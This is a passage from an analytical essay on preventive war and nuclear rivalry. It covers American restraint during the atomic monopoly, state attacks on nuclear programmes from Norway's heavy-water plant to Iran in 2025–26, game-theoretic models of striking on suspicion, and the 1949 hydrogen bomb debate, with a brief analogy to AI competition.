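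Berlin was the main test of this approach. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the land routes to the city's western sectors. Truman supplied them by air and, in July, sent B-29 bombers to Britain. Newspapers described these as atomic bombers, but none had been modified to carry an atomic bomb. The deployment hinted at a nuclear threat, but Truman never followed it with an ultimatum.

That same month the military asked Truman to transfer the bombs from civilian to military custody, and he refused. Lilienthal, who by then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, wrote in his diary that Truman had said the bomb was not a military weapon, because it was used to wipe out women, children and unarmed people. But in September Truman told his defence secretary, James Forrestal, that he would order its use if he had to.

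The hint achieved little. Stalin kept the blockade going for about ten months after the bombers arrived, and lifted it in May 1949, when the airlift had clearly succeeded. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transport planes. The American bomb may have been part of the reason, but so may the risk of starting a war that Stalin did not want, with or without nuclear weapons.

### The case for attacking first

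Some people thought the United States should exploit its advantage before it disappeared. Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary* lists the advocates whom the political scientist George Quester discusses in *Nuclear Monopoly*. They include Groves, Winston Churchill, the physicist Leo Szilard, the mathematician John von Neumann, the bomber commander Curtis LeMay and a secretary of the navy. Quester thinks few people advocated the idea publicly. More may have supported it privately, since Gentile writes that it became widespread among American military planners. He adds that leaders were "often cryptic" about it because striking first went against a powerful American ideal.

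Von Neumann was not cryptic: "If you say why not bomb them tomorrow, I say why not today?"

The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who was known as a pacifist, thought that only a world government with a monopoly of major weapons could prevent a nuclear war, and that the Soviet Union was the main obstacle to such a government. In an article of October 1945 he proposed forming an American-led confederation and pressing Moscow to join. If it still refused after time for reflection, he wrote, war would be justified, and a pretext "would not be difficult to find". Hayhurst (1991) counts at least twelve occasions between 1945 and 1949 on which Russell proposed putting pressure on the Soviet Union to accept international control.

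In *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?*, Blitz defends Russell, arguing that he recommended a threat that the Soviet Union could have averted by accepting the Baruch Plan, whereas von Neumann offered it no terms to accept. The best-known example is a talk Russell gave at Westminster School in November 1948. He said that if Soviet aggression continued, there were three possibilities: war before Moscow had the bomb, a far more destructive war afterwards, or submission. Listeners remembered him as recommending the first. Blitz notes that they had forgotten the "if" and an earlier part of the talk in which Russell hoped that Western strength would make war unnecessary.

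Blitz is right about the wording of the public statements, but the distinction matters less than he suggests. A threat avoids war only if the other side gives in, and by 1948 Russell did not expect that. In a letter that May to Walter Marseille, an American psychiatrist, he wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war, and that war would be worthwhile even if it destroyed Western Europe's civilisation for centuries. He had been blunter in September 1945, when he told a friend that only an American war on Russia within two years could save the world, though he "should not dream of advocating" it.

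Russell's later accounts conflict. In 1953 he called the story that he had supported a preventive atomic war a "Communist invention". Asked on the BBC in 1959 whether he had advocated preventive war against the Soviet Union, he replied that it was "entirely true" and that he did not repent. He then described a policy of pressure, and said "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He also claimed he had forgotten his earlier view until Marseille produced the 1948 letter, which is hard to believe because he had expressed that view so often. Hayhurst reports that he also confessed that he regarded the proposal as "the worst thing". Blitz thinks Russell was exasperated and muddled rather than dishonest.

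Russell seems never to have addressed a good reply that was available at the time. In 1947 the diplomat George Kennan argued that patient containment could work because Soviet leaders believed history was on their side and were in no hurry. He also warned that threats could make it impossible for Moscow to yield, even if yielding would otherwise have been sensible. Quester also objects that a successful war would have been "much less than the once-and-for-all solution" its advocates wanted. Other countries could still have built bombs later.

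### NSC-68 and the dismissal of General Anderson

The Soviet test made the argument urgent. In April 1950 American officials finished *NSC 68*, a secret National Security Council policy review that considered four courses: continuing as before, isolation, war, and a rapid military and economic build-up. It fairly presented the case made by supporters of war, who argued that Moscow was already at war with the free world in every sense but open fighting, and that democracies might be unable to mobilise until real war forced them to. *NSC 68* called the second claim a powerful argument in the light of history.

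They rejected war anyway, for three reasons. First, the United States could attack only with atomic weapons, which would not by themselves make the Kremlin surrender, and Soviet forces could still dominate most or all of Eurasia. Second, many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and being responsible for it would be "morally corrosive". Third, still more people in other countries, especially in Western Europe, would doubt that the war was just, which would make it difficult to build a satisfactory peace.

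The drafters ruled out striking first except to counter a blow "on its way or about to be delivered", which excluded preventive attack but allowed pre-emptive attack. They also wrote that Washington was unwilling to use its atomic lead as a threat to force Moscow into agreements, thereby rejecting Russell's policy as well as von Neumann's.

The drafters did not think time was on their side. They feared that the Soviet Union might have 200 bombs by 1954, and they considered that the critical date. Planners assumed that 40 to 60 per cent of the bombs would reach their targets, according to the extract in Air & Space Forces Magazine, so about 100 would fall on the United States and seriously damage it. The drafters proposed using the remaining years of superiority as cover for the build-up, including a faster effort to extend the American lead in weapons technology.

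The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made the debate public. On 25 August the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech that Americans should be willing to start a war to compel peace. The State Department disowned the speech, and Truman later made Matthews ambassador to Ireland. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, the commandant of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites in a week if ordered to. The Air Force suspended him on 1 September, and he soon retired.

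Anderson's removal shows that the administration thought public talk of preventive war was harmful, but it does not show exactly why. He had embarrassed Washington in front of allies whose troops it wanted in Korea, and a general who announces that he is ready to attack gives the other side a reason to strike first. He had been teaching preventive war to officers at the college for some time, but the Air Force acted only after the idea reached the newspapers.

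In *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that such thinking reached far higher than a few outspoken generals. He shows that officials worried constantly about losing nuclear superiority, and that this shaped their decisions. They were cautious in the winter of 1950–51, when they thought the United States was not ready for a general war, and more willing to take risks once the military build-up had improved its chances. If he is right, some of their caution early in the Korean War was postponement rather than restraint.

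### Eisenhower's reflections

Eisenhower returned to the question several times after he became president in 1953. In the letter to Dulles about the cost of deterring Moscow indefinitely, he worried that the expense might lead to war. He added that the United States might have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start one at the most favorable moment. He wrote the letter a month after the Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device.

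In the spring of 1954, a study group working for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, raised the possibility of deliberately bringing on a war before the Soviet hydrogen bomb became a serious threat. The army's chief of staff, Matthew Ridgway, objected that this was contrary to the country's founding principles. Eisenhower objected too, asking senior officers that June what they would do with a victory that left the region from the Elbe to Vladivostok in ruins, without government or communications and with its people starving. In August he told reporters that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed a preventive war. By the end of the year, the government's basic security policy stated that the United States and its allies must reject preventive war.

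*Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (Stimson Center, 2026) claims that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war thought dominance was achievable or safe. The Stimson Center is arguing against the current administration's nuclear plans, so it has a reason to find a pattern without exceptions. Eisenhower fits the claim by mid-1954, though the 1953 letter shows that he had to reason his way to that view.

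### Testing the explanations

#### Too few bombs, and a strong Red Army

Limited military capability mostly explains why the United States held back during the years of its monopoly. In May 1949 a committee appointed by the Joint Chiefs reported that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The attacks would cut its industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not stop its army from advancing into Western Europe. Attacking only the Soviet bomb project was hardly easier, since intelligence officers could not determine the project's exact status.

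The Soviet Union could therefore retaliate even before it had a bomb, because its main weapon was an army that a few dozen bombs could not destroy. The United States had a wide technological lead, but its chance of disarming the Soviet Union (π in the earlier formula) was still low.

A shortage of bombs explains American restraint less well after 1950. By the end of 1952 the United States had perhaps a thousand warheads, while the Soviet Union probably had fewer than a hundred and few good ways to deliver them to American cities. If the shortage had been the main restraint, interest in an attack should have risen steeply. Trachtenberg's evidence suggests that it rose somewhat. But no president came close to ordering an attack, and Western Europe remained as exposed as before.

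#### Moral objection

Scholars have offered two different moral explanations for American restraint. In *Preventive War and American Democracy*, Silverstone argues that Truman's and Eisenhower's officials shared a norm against starting wars. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that people came to regard nuclear weapons themselves as unacceptable, and that deterrence alone cannot explain why nobody has used them since 1945. The historian John Lewis Gaddis has called the reluctance of American leaders in this period "self-deterrence".

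The documents support Silverstone's norm against striking first better than they support an early taboo on using nuclear weapons. Bombing Soviet cities with atomic weapons was central to American plans for any war with the Soviet Union, and Truman was willing to order it as a last resort. Tannenwald does not claim that the taboo was fully formed by then, and Truman's outburst in July 1948 is good evidence that it was beginning. But NSC-68 treats the objection to striking first as a sufficient reason on its own not to do so, and states that such considerations are no less important because they are hard to measure.

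Quester takes the strongest position, that a liberal democracy could not have started a war of mass destruction in cold blood. But American officials never had to choose between their morals and an attack they thought would succeed, and it is easy to reject on principle a plan you already expect to fail. They clearly did not object to hostile action as such, because NSC-68 recommended covert operations to encourage revolt in Soviet satellite states. An official could, however, consistently accept those operations and reject a surprise attack that would kill millions.

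The United States' refusal to make atomic threats is better evidence of a moral or political inhibition than its decision not to start a war. A threat would have demanded less of the country than a war, and secrecy about the stockpile would have made it easier to bluff. But Washington might have held back simply because it expected Stalin to defy a threat, as he more or less did over Berlin.

#### Misjudged time

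The CIA's estimates of when the Soviet Union would build an atomic bomb may help explain the relative calm before 1949, because officials who trusted them saw no need to hurry. This explanation fits well with the sequence of events, since a formal review of preventive war and public calls for it both came within a year of the unexpected Soviet test in 1949.

But the surprise of the first Soviet test did not lead to an attack, and this explanation does not account for restraint after September 1949. It also doesn't fit Truman's senior scientific advisers well, since Bush and Conant had expected a short lead from the start. Misjudging how long the monopoly would last probably did more to delay the debate over attacking than to settle it.

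#### War-weariness and allies

The United States had about 12 million people in uniform in 1945 and about 1.5 million two years later. Voters and soldiers had wanted the army home, and the country would have needed it again to occupy territory if bombing alone had not settled a war with the Soviet Union.

Western Europeans had stronger reasons to object. If war came, they would face Soviet occupation and then American bombing. Russell himself told an Amsterdam audience in October 1947 that Western Europe would "perish as important nations" whatever its policy (*Europe's Fate in New War*, Papers Past). NSC-68 acknowledged that total war would at first mean Soviet occupation for these allies. When Truman said at a press conference in November 1950 that using the bomb in Korea was under active consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, flew to Washington within days to object.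 He also had practical influence, because American bombers relied on British bases.

Allied opinion appears in documents written before the decisions, as it must if this explanation is right. But this explanation is hard to separate from the first. The allies were afraid mainly because the Red Army could reach them, and they would have been more tolerant if the United States had been able to disarm the Soviet Union quickly.

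The United States probably had no attractive way to use its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, so its decision not to attack in those years is weaker evidence of restraint than it may seem. The years from about 1951 to 1953 are stronger evidence. By then American forces could have done the Soviet Union enormous damage, the Soviet Union could do relatively little to American cities, and some influential people wanted to consider an attack. The main reasons for restraint in those years were probably the norm against starting a war and what a war would likely do to Europe. By 1954 the Soviet Union was developing its own hydrogen bombs, and the situation was starting to become one of mutual deterrence.

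### Which kinds of restraint the United States showed

The United States did not use its nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union. It also made little effort to coerce the Soviets with explicit atomic threats, although it intended them to notice the bombers it sent to Britain in 1948.

The United States showed almost no restraint in developing nuclear weapons. It tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, while the Baruch Plan was still under discussion, and its stockpile grew in every year shown in the table. After the Soviet test, Truman also approved work on the hydrogen bomb. In the Baruch Plan, the United States offered to stop later, if the Soviet Union submitted to controls first. Because the United States had to give up almost nothing until Moscow had complied, the offer was also a poor signal of American intentions.

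Concern about provoking the Soviet Union played a small part in American restraint. NSC-68 called for any announcement of the build-up to stress its defensive character, but it did not propose building less for fear of the Soviet reaction. Soviet leaders were more careful to avoid provocation. According to *JOE-1* (2009), they kept their first test secret to avoid giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme, and they were probably stunned when Truman announced the test.

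## When have leaders attacked or sabotaged a rival that was catching up?

The United States let its nuclear monopoly end without a war, but other governments have attacked bomb programmes that worried them. They have struck one another's nuclear facilities more than a dozen times since 1941, and have planned and abandoned other attacks.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes since 1941

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) presents a dataset of the occasions between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a country that did not yet have nuclear weapons. The dataset counts any attack that a government authorised and intended to delay the target's bomb, including wartime raids and surprise attacks in peacetime.

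In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann finds that attackers hit the nuclear programmes of four countries: Germany, Iraq, Iran and Syria. Iraq also fired missiles at Israel's main nuclear plant, but missed. Governments seriously considered attacking the programmes of five other countries (China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and South Africa) but did not. Some programmes were attacked several times. Between 1942 and 1944, for example, Britain and its allies used commandos, bombers and saboteurs against a single heavy-water plant in occupied Norway. One large air raid set the plant's production back by a few months.

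Not all of these attackers were technological leaders. Iranian jets damaged Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1980, days after Iraq invaded Iran, and Iraq later bombed the nuclear power plant Iran was building at Bushehr. Neither country had nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, counted only two attacks outside an existing war, both by Israel, on Iraq in 1981 and on Syria in 2007.

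Three things made states more likely to attack or seriously consider attacking: a history of violent conflict with the target, a highly autocratic government in the target, and widely differing foreign policies. The estimated effect of violent conflict is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), which chance alone would rarely produce. In 2020, Fox and colleagues re-ran Fuhrmann and Kreps's data and code and got the same figures. This rules out a calculation error but doesn't test how the cases were coded, and deciding whether a government "seriously considered" an attack takes a good deal of judgement.

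Fuhrmann and Kreps found that neither the prospect of military retaliation nor concern about international condemnation seemed to deter attackers. This is hard to reconcile with individual cases. According to Fuhrmann, Indira Gandhi approved plans to strike Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called off the raid at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. He also thinks the United States did not attack Chinese and North Korean facilities partly because the military consequences looked too severe.

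The statistics and the cases may both be right. The dataset's main outcome includes both attacks and serious consideration of attacks. If officials usually begin to fear retaliation after they have started considering a strike, that fear would prevent many strikes without making governments less likely to consider them.

In 2007 the Israeli prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked President George W. Bush to bomb the reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar. Bush wrote in his memoirs that the Air Force could have destroyed it with "no sweat", but that bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". He refused, and Israel bombed the reactor in September. This comes close to meeting the test for restraint set out earlier, since Bush had the means, knew it, and turned down a direct request while Syria could do little to retaliate. But the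 evidence is his own later account, and refusing was easier if he expected Israel to bomb the reactor itself.

### Seven cases compared

| Case | Leader's advantage | What the leader knew | What it did | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and the German fleet, 1904–08 | A much larger navy | The number of German ships | Nothing; the proposal never became policy | None |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | More than 20,000 warheads against none | A test was coming; the source of its fuel was misjudged | Studied strikes and sabotage, approached Moscow, held back | None |
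| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | A far larger arsenal | China had already tested a hydrogen bomb | Asked how others would react, then negotiated | None |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | A probable arsenal against none | The reactor's location, but not Iraq's plans for it | Destroyed the reactor | Disputed |
| Stuxnet and Iran, to 2010 | Advanced arsenals against none | A good deal about the main enrichment plant | Secretly damaged equipment | Perhaps months, at most a year or two |
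| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | The same | Which main sites to hit, but perhaps not where all the uranium was | Bombed them | Estimates from under six months to two years |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2026 | The same, with Iran weaker | Iran was not enriching uranium | Attacked again, with much wider aims | Not yet clear |

### Fisher and the German fleet

Admiral John Fisher became the professional head of the Royal Navy in October 1904. Germany had been building a battle fleet since 1898, but Britain's was still far larger, and British policy was to have at least as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. Fisher suggested to King Edward VII that the navy should "Copenhagen" the German fleet before it grew dangerous. He meant a repeat of 1807, when Britain attacked neutral Denmark without warning and carried off its ships. The king is supposed to have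 replied, "My God, Fisher, you must be mad!" Fisher recorded that he raised the idea again in 1908.

No British cabinet took up Fisher's idea of attacking the German fleet. It is hard to say how serious he was, because he enjoyed shocking people and much of the evidence comes from his own letters and recollections. An attack would have started a war with the strongest army in Europe, and Germany's shipyards could have replaced the lost ships in a few years. Britain chose to outbuild Germany, beginning with HMS *Dreadnought*.

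The Germans took the danger more seriously than the British government did. Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German programme, had assumed from the start that his fleet would pass through a "danger zone" in which Britain might destroy it. In February 1905 Arthur Lee, a junior minister at the Admiralty, said publicly that the navy would strike before the other side had read in the papers that war had been declared. Two years later, a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a brief panic in the port of Kiel. A leader can therefore frighten its rival without planning to attack, though Germany kept building its fleet despite the fear.

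### China's programme, 1963–64 and 1969

President Kennedy worried that China would behave more aggressively with a bomb, partly because of its regime and ideological fervour. The options his government considered included sending saboteurs from Taiwan and using tactical nuclear weapons against Chinese facilities, according to *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, an article that Burr and the intelligence historian Jeffrey Richelson based on declassified documents.

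In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy Averell Harriman was in Moscow to negotiate a ban on most nuclear tests. Kennedy also told him to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev did not take up the suggestion.

The idea lost support after Lyndon Johnson became president. A State Department planner, Robert Johnson, concluded in 1964 that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack, which would at best delay the bomb. On 15 September the president and his senior advisers decided against an unprovoked strike, preferring to let China test. They remained open to acting jointly with Moscow, but the Soviet ambassador showed no interest when the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, raised the subject. China exploded its first device on 16 October.

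This is better evidence of restraint than anything from the years of the American monopoly. The United States had an enormous nuclear advantage, China could not strike back in kind, and documents from the time show officials rejecting specific proposals. They had ordinary strategic reasons: the Chinese army was large and close to American allies, and they expected only a modest Chinese arsenal. (Johnson was also seven weeks from an election in which he was running as the cautious candidate.)

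Poor intelligence was another reason for caution. American analysts expected the first Chinese bomb to use plutonium, but debris from the test showed that it used enriched uranium. They had misjudged the uranium plant's progress, so a strike based on their estimates might have prioritized the wrong target.

Five years later the roles were reversed. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in March 1969. That August, Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked a State Department officer over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. The Nixon administration did not want China crushed and gave no encouragement. The Soviet and Chinese prime ministers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began the next month.

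Fuhrmann thinks Moscow seriously considered an attack. It may have, but a government that wanted to frighten its neighbour into negotiating would also ask the same question and make sure the neighbour heard about it. By then China had a few bombs and few ways to deliver them to Soviet cities, and any war would also have involved its enormous army. The Soviet Union could have done far more damage than China, but it could not have been confident of escaping unharmed.

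### Osirak

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. France had supplied the reactor for civilian use, and it was under the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites. The BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* describes it as nearly complete but not yet fuelled. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have produced "three, four, five bombs". A reactor can produce plutonium for weapons, but France and the inspectors made that harder, and Israel did not know exactly what Iraq intended.

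It is still disputed whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb. Iraq lost the central facility of its programme, and Fuhrmann and Kreps add that the raid also helped indirectly, because France refused to continue its assistance. Iraq still had no bomb ten years later.

A Belfer Center policy brief reaches the opposite conclusion, arguing that the attack triggered "a far more focused and determined Iraqi effort" and that Iraq was on the verge of a weapons capability when the 1991 Gulf War interrupted it. On this view, Saddam Hussein funded a secret programme because of the raid, and might not otherwise have started one. Secrecy also protected the programme in 1991, when American bombers missed some facilities that nobody in Washington knew existed.

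Israel's raid on the reactor blocked one route to a bomb and made Iraq try harder on another, technically harder one. The net delay depends on what Iraq would have done with a working reactor under French and international supervision. Israel gained time if Iraq would have cheated successfully within a few years. If supervision would have prevented this, the raid led Iraq to replace a programme that inspectors could watch with one they could not. I can find no document that settles this, and probably none exists, because Saddam Hussein never had to decide what to do with a working reactor.

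### Sabotage and air strikes against Iran

For years the United States worked against Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it. The best-known operation was Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Researchers discovered the worm in 2010. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged it. Outside analysts estimated that Iran removed about a thousand centrifuges, roughly a tenth of those installed. Iran replaced them and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing, so Stuxnet probably delayed the programme by only months, though some officials said a year or two.

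Sabotage has also included violence against people. Two political scientists report, in an article carried by Georgia Tech, that states targeted nuclear scientists nearly 100 times between 1944 and 2025. Several Iranian scientists have been killed, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who died in a November 2020 attack that many blame on Israel.

Washington seems to have preferred sabotage to bombing because it wanted the delay without a war. American press accounts suggest that it also hoped to persuade Israel that bombing was unnecessary. Its preference for sabotage suggests that moral objection was not what kept it from bombing.

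Fuhrmann and Kreps argued in 2012 that an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied. Iran was autocratic, but it had no history of open war with Israel or the United States. Its facilities were also more scattered than Iraq's or Syria's, and its own engineers could rebuild them. In 2024, Israel and Iran struck each other's territory directly, and an attack on Iran's nuclear programme followed within about a year. The prediction failed, but the attack fits Fuhrmann and Kreps's explanation because it came after direct violence between the two countries.

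Israel struck Iran in June 2025. Chatham House's *Israel's strikes might accelerate Iran's race towards nuclear weapons* (2025) attributes the timing to the damage Iran's air defences had suffered the year before and to slow American diplomacy. The United States joined the attack on 22 June, local time, by bombing Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan.

Iran was then close to a bomb without having built one. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that this position did not deter attack, although some strategists expect it to. Iranian leaders had concluded that using the programme as a threat might invite an attack, so they tried to lower tensions while quietly continuing research relevant to weapons. From 2023 to 2025, Iran's security declined as its nuclear capability grew.

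Estimates of how long the strikes delayed Iran's nuclear programme differ by a factor of at least four. According to QOSHE's *Military force may have delayed Iran's nuclear ambitions*, an early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency put the delay at less than six months. *2025 United States strikes on Iranian nuclear sites* cites US officials' estimate of about two years. The delay is hard to estimate partly because a nuclear programme includes more than its buildings. The head of the IAEA said that Iran might have moved its enriched uranium before the strikes.

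The effect on Iran's intentions is just as uncertain. Chatham House warned that the attack might strengthen the case for building a bomb, much as the Osirak raid may have done in Iraq. In *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran*, Eisenstadt (2025) acknowledges this worry but thinks the strikes could also strengthen the case of Iranians who prefer to keep the option of a bomb without building one. He calls the strikes a major gamble that upended a dangerous status quo.

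In February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Iran again. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Israel and the US strike Iran* (2026) reports that Iran was not enriching uranium at the time and that its main sites were still badly damaged. Eight months after the first strikes, Iran had not restored its nuclear programme to its earlier state, though it is unclear whether it was unable to rebuild or did not dare to. According to the article, the programme posed no near-term threat large enough to justify the campaign.

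The theory of preventive war therefore explains the 2026 attack poorly if one looks only at the nuclear programme. According to the Stimson Center, President Trump's stated aims included preventing an Iranian bomb, destroying Iran's missiles, weakening its allies in the region, sinking its navy and overthrowing its government or at least its current leaders. Protests in Iran provided the immediate opening. The attacker had already badly damaged its rival and saw a chance to finish a wider conflict, which it justified partly by the nuclear programme.

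### Why leaders strike on suspicion

In several of these cases the attacker did not know how close the rival was to a bomb, or even whether it was building one. The simple bargaining model of preventive war assumes that both sides can foresee the shift in power. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, point out that most large and rapid shifts result from a decision to invest in weapons, and that a rival can try to hide that decision.

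If the leader can see every investment a rival makes in a bomb programme, there should be no war, because the rival knows that starting a programme will bring an attack and so does not start one. But if the leader may miss the investment, the rival has a reason to try to finish a bomb in secret before the leader can attack. The leader knows this and may attack without firm evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader loses 2 units by striking and 10 if the rival secretly builds a bomb. When the leader has no evidence either way, it does better to strike if it thinks the chance that the rival is arming is above 20 per cent. If the chance were higher, the leader would always strike, and the rival would gain nothing by arming. If it were lower, the leader would never strike on suspicion alone, and the rival would be tempted to arm more often. The rival therefore arms just often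 enough to keep the chance at 20 per cent, which means that four out of five strikes on suspicion hit a country that was not building a bomb.

Mistakes become more common when the leader loses less by striking. If it loses only 1, it becomes undecided when there is a 10 per cent chance that its suspicion is right, and nine out of ten strikes at that level of suspicion are mistakes. Debs and Monteiro reach a similar conclusion about effective preventive attacks. The threat of attack discourages states from arming, so those still attacked are more likely to be innocent. Their main example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

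Uncertainty can also discourage preventive war. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that standard models predict too many of these wars because they assume states know how power will shift. Governments have to estimate the shift from past and present capabilities, and keep revising their estimates. A leader that is unsure whether it is declining has less reason to accept the certain losses of a war.

### When they strike

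In *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, Bas and Coe model when a leader would attack a rival's nuclear programme. The programme has an early stage and a final stage, and the leader only occasionally learns which it has reached. Unless the two sides make a deal, the leader waits to attack until a bomb seems imminent.

Let ε be the chance that the programme moves from the early to the final stage in a given year, and λ the yearly chance that a programme in the final stage produces a bomb. Suppose the leader last knew for certain that the programme was in the early stage i years ago, has learned nothing since, and would know at once if the rival had a bomb. The chance that the programme is now in the final stage is

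S / (S + (1 − ε)ⁱ), where S = Σ (1 − ε)ⁱ⁻ʲ ε (1 − λ)ʲ, summed from j = 1 to i

With ε = 0.2 and λ = 0.1, the leader's estimate rises from 18 per cent after one year to 32, 43 and 52 per cent in the following years. A leader that attacks once its estimate passes 50 per cent will do so in the fourth year, even though it has no new information, because silence alone raises the estimate.

The result changes if the final stage goes faster than the early one. With ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.2, the estimate never rises above 44 per cent, however long the silence lasts. A rival that had reached the final stage long ago would probably have a bomb by now, so the absence of one is partly reassuring. This leader never attacks on silence alone, and the rival's first bomb may come as a surprise, as the Soviet test did in 1949.

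A leader that insists on firm evidence before attacking also risks letting the rival get the bomb first. If the leader has a 30 per cent chance each year of detecting a programme in its final stage, and the rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of finishing (λ = 0.1), the rival gets its bomb before being detected about 27 per cent of the time.

Some policies that look sensible may also backfire in the model, including sabotage and better intelligence, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Nuclear Dynamics and Conflicting Effects of Foreign Policy Initiatives*. The leader can have reason to attack a fast programme at once but can wait if the programme is slow, so sabotage that slows a programme may make it safer for the rival to start one. In later work, Bas and Coe find that deals to stop a programme are most likely either early or late. Late deals have to be more generous, and a rival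 that expects one will refuse an early offer.

Waiting makes an attack less effective. Of sixteen attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, the ones that delayed a program came well before it was close to a bomb, and the delay was modest. A government also has the weakest legal justification for attacking that early. By the time the danger is clear, the rival may have several sites, a stock of material and people who know how to start again, as Iran did in 2025.

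Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria came early in this sense, since neither country was on the verge of a bomb. But both targets were reactors that had not yet started operating, and bombing a working reactor can spread radioactive material. Israel therefore had a deadline, after which a strike would become much harder to carry out. This suggests a small amendment to Bas and Coe: the attacker acts on how soon its last good opportunity will pass, which can be years before the rival has a weapon.

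### What the record leaves out

The countries attacked were mostly much weaker than their attackers, and none of the four attacked since 1945 had nuclear weapons at the time. In *Unfair Fights*, Schub uses a model to argue that a larger initial gap in power makes preventive conflict more likely, and that a rising state approaching and passing parity is less of a danger than people have long supposed. Syria in 2007 fits the model well. It was far weaker than Israel in conventional forces, and one new facility might have changed the balance of power between them.

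The record is therefore a poor guide to how often a leader would attack a strong rival. The United States considered attacking a nuclear-armed Soviet Union in the early 1950s, and the Soviet Union considered attacking a nuclear-armed China in 1969. Israel probably had a nuclear arsenal when Iraq fired at its Dimona plant during the 1991 Gulf War. But no leader has carried out a preventive campaign against a nuclear-armed rival's programme. Because China has nuclear weapons, the 1969 case is a closer precedent for an American attack on Chinese AI projects than Osirak is. A covert operation like Stuxnet might carry less risk of war.

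The list of targets also leaves out countries that were deterred by threats. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a visible and credible threat of attack stops some countries from starting a programme at all. The small number of attacks therefore does not show that leaders rarely want to attack, because the weakest rivals may have given them no reason to.

Secrecy hides other cases. Horschig notes in *Turning a Blind Eye* that few countries have openly admitted using force to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, although several operations have gone on quietly. Sabotage that looks like an accident may never enter a dataset, and an idea that a leader dismisses in conversation may leave no document. Records can also make attacks seem more likely than they were, since officials make contingency plans for attacks that nobody intends to order. Historians also know far more about governments that open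 their archives. The Soviet question of August 1969, for example, is on record largely because the American at the lunch wrote it down.

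## When have leaders declined to build the next weapon first?

A leader that leaves its rival's programme alone must still decide how fast to run its own. Building the next weapon first gives the leader a temporary advantage, but it also shows the rival that the weapon works, and it can devalue the older weapons in which the leader is furthest ahead. Governments have rarely debated these tradeoffs in writing before deciding. The best-documented exception is the American debate over the hydrogen bomb.

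### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

An atomic bomb gets its energy from splitting heavy nuclei. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to ignite a second fuel, such as deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. Adding more of this cheap fuel makes the explosion larger, limited only by what an aircraft or ship can carry. By 1949 American physicists had worked for seven years on the theory of this bomb, which they called the "Super", without finding a workable design. After the Soviet atomic test that August, supporters including the physicist Edward Teller, Senator McMahon and Atomic Energy Commission member Lewis Strauss called for an all-out effort to build it.

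The Commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired. The committee met on 29 and 30 October, and none of the eight members present endorsed the proposal. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, though nobody could be sure that any design would work without testing it. But they doubted that the country needed the weapon. They could not tell whether the Super would destroy more area per dollar than atomic bombs, and they thought using it would go much further than using the atomic bomb towards a policy of exterminating civilians.

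The members disagreed about what the United States should promise. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wanted an unqualified commitment not to build the Super, which they said "might become a weapon of genocide". They hoped that American restraint would set an example. If the Soviet Union built a Super anyway and used it, they wrote, "reprisals by our large stock of atomic bombs would be comparably effective". The United States could rely on that stock because it was far ahead. According to Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, the Soviet Union did not have enough plutonium for a second bomb until 1 November 1949, two days after the committee met.

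The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted the president to say that starting such a programme was wrong, and to invite other countries to pledge not to build the weapon. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because other countries could probably detect a test. The Commission took them to mean that the United States should hold back only if the Soviet Union made the same promise, but their statement does not clearly set this condition.

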